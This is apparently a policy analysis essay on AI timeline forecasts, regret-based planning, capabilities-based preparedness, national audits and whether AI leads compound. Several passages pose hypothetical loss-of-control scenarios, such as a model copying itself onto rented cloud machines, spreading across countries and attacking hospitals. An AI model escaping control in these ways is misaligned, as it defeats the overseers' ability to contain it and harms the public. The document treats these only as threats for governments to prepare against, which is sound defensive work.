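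Kokotajlo estimates a doubling time of five months, a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a speed-up of 2 today. These figures put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A study by METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Using 1.04 moves the date to April 2030. The date therefore varies by about two and a half years depending on which estimate of today's speed-up is used.

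Kokotajlo also found it striking that three methods gave him nearly the same date, one based on the length of tasks AI can complete, one on the coding speed-up and one on company revenue. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs for all three. The update says its authors may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

### The forecasters' record

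A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Nobody can test this directly for AGI forecasts, because AGI would arrive only once. Short-term AI forecasts provide some evidence, and much of it suggests that expert panels underestimate progress.

In the spring survey, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the improvement the median expert had forecast by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially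 underestimating progress.

Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too cautious.

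The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, and now estimates that actual progress is about 75% as fast. Because experts have erred in both directions, a planner can't correct for their bias by moving every forecast the same way.

Crowds have done better than chance at forecasting AI, though perhaps not by much. Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25.

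Readers can also misread forecasts about scenarios, even when forecasters answer the question correctly. In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description at the end of 2030. That share is different from the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who is sure that 2030 will look ambiguous might expect a quarter of the panel to choose rapid progress, without believing that it has a one-in-four chance. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the framing error, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. A ministry that had copied the original numbers into a budget model would have used the wrong weights.

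### Regret, in an invented example

Suppose a government has to choose between three plans. Plan A prepares for very fast change, with emergency funds and a large computing reserve. Plan B helps companies and public services use the AI that already exists. Plan C does some of both. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points of benefit each plan brings in each of the three worlds, and its average benefit under different probabilities for those worlds.

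| Plan | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated pace | Average at 5/50/45 | Average at 30/50/20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 10 | **7.5** | 5.0 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 | 4.8 | **6.3** | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.9 | **3** |

Plan A is best under the appliedAI Institute's weights. If the plateau instead has a 30% chance and acceleration 20%, plan B is best and A is worst. Two officials who agree on what each plan would do could therefore recommend different plans.

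Regret is the difference between what a plan achieves in a world and what the best plan would have achieved there. In the plateau, A brings nothing and B brings 8, so A's regret is 8. B has the same regret in the accelerated world, where it brings 2 and A brings 10. C is not the best plan in any world, but its regret is never more than 3. A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small would choose C, and it could do so without agreeing on probabilities.

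A forecaster would reply that if the 5/50/45 weights are right, choosing C gives up 1.1 points on average. The regret rule also gives a world with a 5% chance the same weight as one with a 50% chance. If the government removes the plateau from its list, A's largest regret falls from 8 to 1, and A becomes the best plan. So the rule still depends on a judgement about whether the plateau is likely enough to include. Discarding a world, as the Centre for Future Generations did with many of its 512, can change which plan the rule picks.

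Weights also don't have to be precise to be useful. Suppose continued pace stays at 50% and the government moves probability from acceleration to the plateau. Plan A is best until the plateau reaches about 19%, C is best between 19% and 25%, and B is best above 25%. The chance of a plateau could be three times the appliedAI Institute's 5% without changing the choice. Asking experts whether that chance is below 19% is much easier than getting them to agree on a number.

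Robust Decision Making, the method associated with Lempert and colleagues at RAND, uses thresholds like these. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They test it on a computer against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it does badly. Then they change the plan, or ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. They may use probabilities, but only at the end and only where they affect the decision. In the invented example, the analysts would find that A fails in a plateau and look for a version of A that loses less there.

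The method has mostly helped with problems in areas such as water, climate and energy. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), for example, cites a British study that used it to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes. Analysts in these fields can often use tested models of rivers or power grids to calculate results from their assumptions. Nobody has an equally good model of how AI changes a country's strength, so the points in a table about AI would themselves be guesses. Officials who disagree about whether acceleration has a 20% or a 45% chance may also disagree about whether plan A is worth 10 points or 4 if acceleration happens.

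### What a signpost is worth

A government can also put off part of the decision until it knows more. Suppose it could wait a year for a signpost that shows for certain which world it is in, and then choose the best plan for that world. If the delay lowers every score by one point, waiting scores 7 in the plateau, 6 at continued pace and 9 in the accelerated world. Its largest regret is 1, lower than C's.

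Someone who trusts the appliedAI Institute's weights would expect an average of 7.4 points from waiting and 7.5 from choosing A immediately, so waiting looks slightly worse. With the 30/50/20 weights, waiting averages 6.9 points and the best immediate plan 6.3. Probabilities can therefore affect even the decision to wait for better information.

A delay would probably do more harm in a faster world. If waiting loses no points in the plateau, one point at continued pace and five in the accelerated world, its largest regret is 5, and C is the safer choice again. This is a serious weakness of signposts for AI, because a government has the least time to react in the accelerated world, where reacting matters most. A sensible compromise is to start with C and agree now which events would justify moving money towards A or B.

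Real signposts are also less certain than the one in the example. A high test score might mean that AI can do the work, or that developers trained their models for the test. The appliedAI Institute counts stagnation below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, as a sign of a plateau. It reports a best score of 84.6%, well above that threshold, but still gives a plateau a 5% chance. This is reasonable, since one test can't rule out a plateau. Governments should therefore agree on several signposts and expect some of them to conflict.

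### RAND's middle position

Sarma and colleagues look for a position between trusting forecasts and ignoring them. Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers had to correct invented citations and claims that went further than their sources. The report's recommendations are therefore best judged by their reasoning, which is mostly sound.

Sarma and colleagues mainly suggest that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of searching for the best plan for a single date. One group of experts expects today's methods to produce AGI by the early 2030s if developers keep adding computing power. Others think AGI needs new ideas and might arrive in the 2050s or later. A planner who averaged 2031 and 2055 would prepare for 2043, a date neither group expects. It is more useful to write a scenario for each view and see which preparations appear in both. Sarma and colleagues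 expect these to include technical staff in government, the ability to test AI systems, and ways of tracking progress.

They also rate the trends in computing power and investment behind forecasts as robust signals, and the specific dates forecast for AGI as weak ones. They take the general shift towards earlier dates seriously because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. However, they acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so these methods may be less independent than they look.

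They also point out that a government can learn little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether its own policy would change that chance. This is a limitation of the invented table, which treats the pace of progress as outside the government's control. That is fair for a small country that trains no leading models, but the United States or China could speed AI up or slow it down, and either government would need a forecast for each policy it might choose. A published forecast can also influence events. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips improve, and the chip industry used it as a shared target for decades.

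For decisions that depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment. These include the automation of AI research and AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. But they warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that researchers had expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They doubt that anyone can specify the right response to a threshold in advance.

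These two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger commits the government to a review and leaves the response open. Such a trigger is easier to agree on but also easier to ignore, because nobody has to act on the review and officials could simply decide to keep watching. A government could reduce this risk by naming the official who must call the review, setting a deadline and preparing the likely options beforehand.

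### Calibration and delay

Much of the dispute is about whether the forecasts are calibrated well enough for the decision at hand. In the invented example, a forecaster who can tell a 5% chance from a 30% chance is useful, but one who can't tell 15% from 25% can't settle the choice. Sarma and colleagues want more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would show whose forecasts deserve more weight. Forecasters who do well on those questions might not do well on events decades away. Even the appliedAI Institute's shorter projections will be hard to grade in 2029, because one outcome can't show whether 45% was the right probability.

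For other decisions, the need for probabilities depends on whether the decision can wait. According to the appliedAI Institute, a data centre takes two to four years from decision to opening, and public procurement in Europe takes one to two years. A country that waits for a signpost in 2028 before ordering a data centre will get it between 2030 and 2032, after the institute's 36-month period has ended. It has to decide before the signpost appears, using whatever probabilities it can defend. The same country can wait for job losses before it pays for emergency retraining, provided that the law and the programme are already in place.

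## Working out which capabilities a state lacks

Officials can't tell which capabilities their country lacks until someone has listed all the laws, staff and equipment that a varied set of scenarios would require. Making that list takes much longer than checking for a single item, such as a law on emergency retraining, which can be done in an afternoon. Defence planners developed a procedure for making such lists, and AI researchers later borrowed it.

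### Planning for more than one war

The US Department of Defense used to design its forces around a specific enemy in a specific war. Davis's 2002 RAND study for the department, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, described an alternative called capabilities-based planning. A government using this method looks for capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and chooses among them within a budget. According to the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), the older method's main fault was relying on single scenarios, more than planning against particular threats. Planners can still name China or North Korea as threats, as long as they also consider other wars.

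Davis starts with 15 possible conflicts, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. Naming a conflict is of little use by itself, because the difficulty of a war depends on circumstances such as how much warning there is. From the list he picks out missions that matter in many wars, such as halting an invading army quickly. He leaves out capabilities that the armed forces will build without prompting from the defence secretary, such as the air force's ability to win control of the air. He also describes each mission as a result, such as halting an army within 100 kilometres, rather than as a means that may help to achieve it, such as extra communications bandwidth.

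A mission usually has several components, and one weak component can make the whole mission fail. In Davis's example, aircraft must get past the enemy's air defences before they can attack an advancing army. If this takes five days and the army moves at 35 kilometres a day, the army will advance 175 kilometres before the first attack, however good the aircraft are.

The last step is to choose within the budget. Davis uses invented figures to rank options by effectiveness per dollar. A $50 million package of small bombs comes first and a $2 billion package of command and intelligence systems comes last, although the expensive package is more effective overall.

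### Twelve terrorist attacks and three natural disasters

The US government then applied the method to civil emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) starts from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Officials listed the tasks that each scenario would require, almost 4,800 in total, and derived 37 capabilities from them, such as evacuating citizens or treating a sudden rush of patients. They set measurable targets for many of these, such as informing people within 15 minutes that they have been ordered to take shelter. The department wanted to know how prepared the country needed to be, how prepared it was, and which gaps to close first.

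The scenarios leaned heavily towards terrorism. *Homeland Security*, a 2005 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 12 terrorist attacks and only three natural disasters: an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The White House council that developed the scenarios left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, as well as industrial and transport accidents. It excluded hazards that the country already knew how to handle and those that needed only some of the capabilities another scenario required. The Department of Homeland Security defended the emphasis on terrorism, saying it made up for the country's lack of experience with such attacks.

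Using the scenarios to choose training exercises is sensible, but they also affected funding. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea 2005) put federal preparedness grants at roughly $3.6 billion for 2005. From the following year, state and local governments would have to comply with the new system to qualify for the money. Some people worried that national concern about terrorism would displace local priorities such as natural disasters.

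Mengesha and colleagues cite this case as a warning that terrorism scenarios skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The bias was real but limited, since GAO found that most of the capabilities apply to every kind of emergency and only preventing terrorist attacks requires unique ones. A hospital, for example, needs spare beds after an earthquake as well as after a bombing. The list's four prevention capabilities cover intelligence, investigation and the detection of weapons such as nerve agents. A planner who had started with 12 natural disasters would probably have written that part quite differently and much of the rest similarly.

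Including a scenario doesn't guarantee that a country is ready for it. A major hurricane was among the 15 scenarios, yet the United States responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, when the new system was only months old.

The list also lasted longer than the threats that had shaped it. *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches all 37 capabilities to the "core capabilities" that later replaced them, though a few fit poorly. Mengesha and colleagues complain that scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping American planning long after the threats had changed. This is a good reason to review a scenario set regularly, although the outdated scenarios may have done little harm where the capabilities suited any disaster.

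### The scenarios in the AI pilot

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applies the same procedure to AI. They chose four classes of threat they considered particularly severe. For each class, they declared in advance three yes-or-no axes on which the scenarios would differ, to make any bias visible.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is access to the AI concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
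| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI in this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI-enabled biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI in this way? Is access to the AI concentrated? |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access to the AI concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

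Three such axes give eight combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations apparently have none. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers took the most severe one. They rated severity (S) as 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence, and seven scenarios got a 3.

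The pilot's scenarios are therefore weighted towards extreme events, much as the American ones were weighted towards terrorism. They would poorly suit a government that expects slow progress. When the researchers compared them with the British government's five worlds for 2030, every scenario could happen in at least two worlds, but only about 14% of them fitted the world with the slowest progress.

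A more serious omission for comparing states is that none of the axes records which country has the AI or the data centres. There is also no class for a country whose foreign supplier cuts off its access to AI, though the method could easily accommodate one.

### Rating one capability in one scenario

The pilot pairs each function with a target, as in "contain × compute". Mengesha and colleagues took four targets from an earlier classification of technical AI governance, added seven, and arrived at 65 capabilities. Raters then answer five questions about each capability in each scenario.

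| Criterion | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it improve the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
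| Externalities (X) | How much harm would using it do? | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe) |

The yes-or-no questions are called gates. If a capability isn't applicable, the raters leave the other answers blank.

The answers depend on when the government acts, so the raters divide each scenario into stages. They look for the first stage at which action is needed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and its action would reach the target. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented cloud machines. On the first day action is needed, but the government doesn't know it. After a week the cloud company reports strange activity, and an order to disconnect the machines would work. After two weeks the model has spread to several countries, and disconnecting one company's machines achieves little. The raters would judge effectiveness at the end of the first week, and then ask whether an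 unprepared government could still get the order out before the model spread.

They also assume that any capability needed earlier in the response is missing and any later one is in place. For example, they judge containment as though the government had no good system for detecting the problem. This makes the ratings more consistent, but a country with excellent detection could act earlier than the ratings suggest.

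### Five rules for setting priorities

The priorities a government draws from the completed ratings depend on the rule it chooses. It then calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies that rule. In an invented example, disconnecting the rented machines is applicable and necessary, with an effectiveness of 3. Its externalities are rated 2 because hospitals use the same cloud company, and the scenario's severity is 2.

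| Rule | The scenario counts if | Does the example count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret: it helps without severe side effects | A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Decisive-only: it changes the course of the crisis | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Do-no-harm: it costs only money and effort | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 | No |
| Load-bearing: it helps and has no substitute | N = yes and E ≥ 2 | Yes |
| Worst-case: it is load-bearing in an existential scenario | N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S = 3 | No |

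The paper also gives a looser version of the worst-case rule, called insurance, which accepts a severity of 2 or 3. The example would pass this version. A government that wanted to insure itself against disaster would therefore have to decide whether a global catastrophe is bad enough to count.

The no-regret formula counts only the scenarios in which a capability helps, so it can favor capabilities that do harm in others, even though Mengesha and colleagues describe the rule as selecting capabilities that never backfire. A capability that helped in 20 of 28 scenarios and did severe harm in the other eight would score 71%, higher than one that helped in 19 and never did any harm. Officials could fix this by rejecting any capability with externalities of 3 in any scenario, or at least by checking those scenarios separately.

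None of the rules uses the answer about deployability (D), so a capability can rank highly even if a government could improvise it. To turn the ranking into a list of things to prepare, a planner has to keep only the capabilities for which D is "no".

A share of scenarios is also a kind of average. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009), which looks at how many field vehicles an army would need in 2025, advises against averaging over scenarios. Averages suit repeated measurements with random errors, but each scenario is a different possible future. A capability that is vital in only one scenario gets a very low average. Planning only for the worst case, on the other hand, overstates the resources a country needs. Running several rules side by side, as the pilot does, is a reasonable response to both problems.

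### Thirteen capabilities out of 65

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of using a panel of experts. They describe the results as illustrations of what the method could show.

All but one of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. The raters found that 62% of loss-of-control cases called for a capability that a government could not improvise, compared with 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that existing institutions can handle part of the work in biological and cyber crises. Few countries have an equivalent institution for an AI system that its developer can no longer control.

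In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. The researchers conclude that a government with only some of them might as well have none, much as good aircraft are useless while the enemy's air defences hold. That is probably too strong, because a yes-or-no question about failure can't capture a partial response that limits the damage. But a response that needs 12 capabilities could be fragile. If a government had all 12 and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 28%.

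Two coordination capabilities, getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. They were often useful but rarely enough to end a crisis, so they did not lead under the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, getting institutions to act scored 0.04, or about one of the 28 scenarios, while containing a deployed system scored 0.32, or about nine.

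Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with coordination, because it is inexpensive and governments can do it before they agree on which risks matter most. They suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking existing contacts with AI developers, vendors and allied regulators. This advice would be sound even if the pilot's numbers were wrong. They cite Chatham House research which found that officials built networks of contacts only after the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 had begun.

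The findings about containment are harder to reconcile. The researchers compared the capabilities needed in global catastrophes with those needed in existential scenarios, and concluded that only the existential ones require containment of compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. But if containing a deployed system is decisive in about nine scenarios and only seven are existential, at least two others need it as well. The paper has no severity ratings for the cyber scenarios, which may explain the mismatch. Until this is resolved, a government shouldn't assume that shutdown powers are useful only for preventing human extinction.

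One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability. The researchers think that either their list is missing something or the problem isn't the kind of emergency they study. Many governments worry about this outcome, and a list of crisis powers may not help them much.

A full set of ratings would require up to 9,100 answers from a single rater, with five questions for each of the 1,820 pairs formed by 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but they want to check them against experts before relying on them. They also acknowledge that many ratings are informed guesses, because no state has ever attempted some of these actions. They don't assign weights to the scenarios, but they accept that the mix of scenarios has a similar effect. If the library contained more cyberattacks, capabilities against cyberattacks would score higher.

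The method ranks capabilities by priority but doesn't set a budget, so it stops short of Davis's last step. It doesn't specify when a government should pay for a capability it may need later. It also sets no targets like the 15 minutes for a shelter order, so a government that takes ten days to cut off a data centre could claim the same capability as one that takes ten minutes.

### Checking two countries against the same list

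The pilot's question about deployability assumes a generally competent government, but real governments vary, so Mengesha and colleagues propose auditing each country against the same list. Britain already does something similar for other emergencies, and in 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. But the British risk register lists AI as a chronic risk instead of a possible sudden emergency, and no public body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities the departments collectively need.

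As an example, an auditor checks two invented countries, Northland and Southland, for the same five capabilities. Northland hosts large data centres, and Southland has none. An AI model has escaped onto rented machines in Northland and is attacking hospitals in Southland.

| Capability | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Detect × AI incidents | No: cloud companies report to nobody | Yes: hospitals report attacks within an hour |
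| Mobilise × institutions | No: three ministries each think another is in charge | Yes: one office is in charge and has rehearsed |
| Contain × compute | Yes: the law allows an immediate shutdown | No: the machines are abroad |
| Protect × infrastructure | Yes: hospitals can work offline | Yes: hospitals can work offline |
| Act jointly × other governments | No: no agreement with Southland | No: no agreement with Northland |

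Only Northland can stop the attack at its source, even though it has two of the five capabilities and Southland has three. Building data centres in Southland wouldn't help, because the escaped model would still be running in Northland. Southland needs an agreement that Northland will shut down dangerous machines on request. The agreement would be of little use if nobody in Northland had the authority to respond, so Southland's preparedness depends partly on closing that gap in Northland.

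The delay could greatly increase the number of copies Northland has to deal with. Suppose the number doubles every hour and Southland notices the attack after one hour. If Northland shuts down the machines an hour later, it has four copies to deal with. If its ministries spend 11 hours deciding who is in charge, it has 4,096.

The comparison between states depends on the scenario. If criminals used AI to design a pathogen, the location of the data centres would matter much less than hospital beds and laboratories. If Northland decided to stop selling computing power to foreigners, only Southland would be in trouble. An auditor should compare countries scenario by scenario, because a single total would hide these differences.

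### Europe, Canada and the United States

Researchers have already assessed some governments by other methods. They asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but those results give some idea of what an audit might find.

RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* assesses the European Union's strategic awareness, its competitive position and leverage, and the robustness of its current policies. It finds that awareness of the most advanced AI is uneven across European governments and that Europe has little leverage over the AI supply chain. It concludes that Europe is underprepared and may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline relative to others. RAND Europe recommends an official report on AGI preparedness with the political weight of Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

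Most of the evidence on competitive position concerns the technical gap. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* reports that Europe has just 5% of the world's AI compute and that its models are six to 12 months behind the leading ones. The same summary compares the EU AI Office's €46 million in funding with the £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. These budgets are what Davis calls inputs, and the two bodies have different jobs, since the EU office enforces a law while the British institute mainly does research and testing. The comparison suggests that Europe could afford more experts, but it can't show whether either body could handle a crisis.

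The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* goes straight from scenarios to policy options, without first listing state capabilities. It identifies 20 options for Europe that perform well in all five of the Centre's scenarios. Officials can adopt these at once, but requiring measures to do well in every scenario could exclude some that are vital in only one or two, such as the containment powers that were rarely needed but decisive in the pilot.

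Canada's government explored the subject in a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The organisers built five scenarios for 2030 by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

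| Scenario | Main response |
|---|---|
| AI stalls at roughly its current level | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society is vulnerable | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more actors have controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
| One actor has controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
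| Superintelligence escapes human control | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building it |

In three of the five scenarios, Canada cannot carry out the main response alone. The report also recommends preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, which would require the consent of the United States and China. If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to prepare agreements that those powers could join later. This is a sensible role for a country like Canada. However, the report describes its findings as preliminary and doesn't examine which agencies, powers or staff Canada already has.

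Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) come closest to the pilot's approach in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They tested the US federal government against three scenarios: an AI system escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor steals model weights, and someone misuses a public model to make biological weapons. For each, they asked how the government would detect the threat, how it would respond and what it lacked. In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees worry about national security but don't know whom in government to contact.

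They recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors inside the companies. They also wanted an AI emergency unit, regular drills, and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. The National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks at the time.

Their assessment describes the government in 2024, and some gaps may have closed since. California has had a law on reporting AI incidents since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. But these are state laws, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that a duty to report is of limited use if the office receiving the report can't trace or contain the problem.

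### Gaps that recur and gaps that depend on the country

Two needs appear in all three assessments, while others depend on the country or on what the researchers chose to examine.

| Need | European Union | Canadian workshop | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of advanced AI and its risks | Uneven between governments | A deeper, shared understanding of the risks | Interviews and auditors inside AI companies |
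| Joint action with other countries | A question for the proposed preparedness report | The main response in three of five scenarios | Agreed limits and fast communication in a crisis |
| Clear responsibility in a crisis | Not a main finding | Not a main finding | A clearer division between agencies |
| Compute and leading models | Little compute, and models 6 to 12 months behind | Not assessed | Protection of American models against theft |

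The evidence that states need knowledge of AI is stronger than the evidence that they need to act jointly, because the need for knowledge also came up in games with very different scripts. Officials who don't know what AI systems can do will struggle to recognise an emergency, whether or not their country builds such systems. All states plausibly need joint action too, since computing power can be in one country and the victims in another. But cooperation is easy to recommend, so the fact that researchers often recommend it is weaker evidence that any particular government lacks the means to cooperate.

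The studies aren't fully independent. Mengesha and colleagues took some of their functions from interventions that Wasil and colleagues had proposed, so the two studies were likely to agree on some points. The Centre for Future Generations helped write the European assessment and then used it as a basis for its own policy options.

A lack of clear responsibility may well be common among states, though two of the assessments didn't look for it closely. An auditor can easily check for it by asking several ministries who would lead the response to an escaped model and comparing their answers.

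The gaps in the last row vary much more by country. The United States has the models that others want to steal, so its companies' security is a national concern. Europe has fewer such models to protect and more reason to worry about losing access to foreign ones. More data centres in Europe would reduce its dependence on foreign models, but they would help against an escaped model only if European governments could also order the centres to shut down.

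## Whether a country's technical lead lasts

RAND estimates that European AI models are six to 12 months behind the leading ones. How much Europe should spend to close that gap depends on how the gap would change without the spending. If followers reliably catch up, European governments can leave the most expensive training runs to American companies and spend their own money on using the results. But if a lead grows once AI systems do AI research, a gap of a few months today could become too large to close at any budget. Most of the evidence on whether leads last comes from the rivalry between the United States and China, whose developers make nearly all the models at or near the frontier, the best level of AI at a given time.

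### Why a lead might grow

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that if AI systems automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead will grow for as long as the race continues. Its systems could eventually give it a decisive advantage over every other state. Both superpowers can foresee this, so each will race unless an agreement stops dangerous AI development. The race then ends with either one superpower dominating everybody else, the losing side starting a war to stop the leader's research, or the AI escaping human control.

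War is most likely if the losing side can tell that it is losing. If AI research turns out to be predictable, or easy to spy on, the laggard will at some point realise that waiting means total defeat. The trailing rival in the thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues faces the same choice between war and waiting. Smaller states can do little except attach themselves to one superpower and hope that it wins, avoids a war, keeps control of its AI and continues to treat them well.

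All this depends on AI becoming good enough to automate research. If progress levels off before then, access to the best AI no longer determines the outcome by itself, and the outcome is much harder to predict.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why automation could make such a difference. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because training more researchers takes a long time, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows far faster. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much compute for their largest training runs, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Improvements after the initial training add roughly another factor of three, though this is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. This growth has little effect on the total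 research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. AI research probably falls in between, because testing a new training method takes a lot of chips.

Their argument concerns the speed of progress worldwide. If every country got the same speed-up on the same day, none would overtake another. A country's lead compounds only if it can keep most of the speed-up for itself.

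### Why followers might catch up

A follower has several advantages over the leader. It knows that a new capability is possible, it can steal or imitate the leader's model, and it can wait for somebody else to publish a similar one. Some observers think followers are catching up now. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. By contrast, they say, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

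Falling costs also help countries that are behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, with a developer whose budget never grows. The poorer developer's models still improve because chips become cheaper and algorithms more efficient. If better algorithms alone triple the value of compute each year, then after four years the same chips can do work that would have taken 81 times as many at the start.

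Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman turned the disagreement into scenarios in an essay for Foreign Affairs, reproduced in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or putting its resources elsewhere. Two possible answers to each question give eight scenarios, and the table shows the four in which superintelligence is possible.

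| Copying a breakthrough is | China is | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | An arms race, with export controls as tight as it can enforce and perhaps a new Manhattan Project |
| Hard | Not racing | A period alone at the frontier, and a decision about how to use it |
| Easy | Racing | Superintelligence in many hands, so resilience matters more than containment |
| Easy | Not racing | A brief lead, and competition from cheap Chinese versions of American systems |

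This grid is most useful for separating China's effort from the difficulty of copying. A lag of several months might mean that China is trying its hardest and can't catch up, or that it could catch up but prefers to spend its money on robots and factories. Sullivan and Feldman think that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. A planner who judged the difficulty of copying from China's lag when it wasn't racing would underestimate how quickly it could catch up.

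Sullivan and Feldman see some room for a lead to compound even where copying is easy. They expect the United States to keep racing in that case, because the first country to reach a breakthrough can start work on the next one while others are still copying the last.

### A half-year lead on two growth curves

Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, half a year later. Capability here means some open-ended quantity, such as the amount of useful work a country's AI systems can do, and t is the time in years. If capability grows as exp(t), the leader always has exp(t) ÷ exp(t − 0.5) = exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as much as the follower. If capability grows as exp(t²), the ratio is exp(t² − (t − 0.5)²) = exp(t − 0.25), which grows every year.

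| Time in years | Leader ÷ follower with exp(t) | Leader ÷ follower with exp(t²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 15.6 |

The follower is half a year behind in every row. A steady six-month lag therefore fits both curves and doesn't prove that leads don't compound. The curves differ in how fast the frontier moves. The growth rate is always 1 on the first curve and 2t on the second, where it is 2 after one year and 6 after three.

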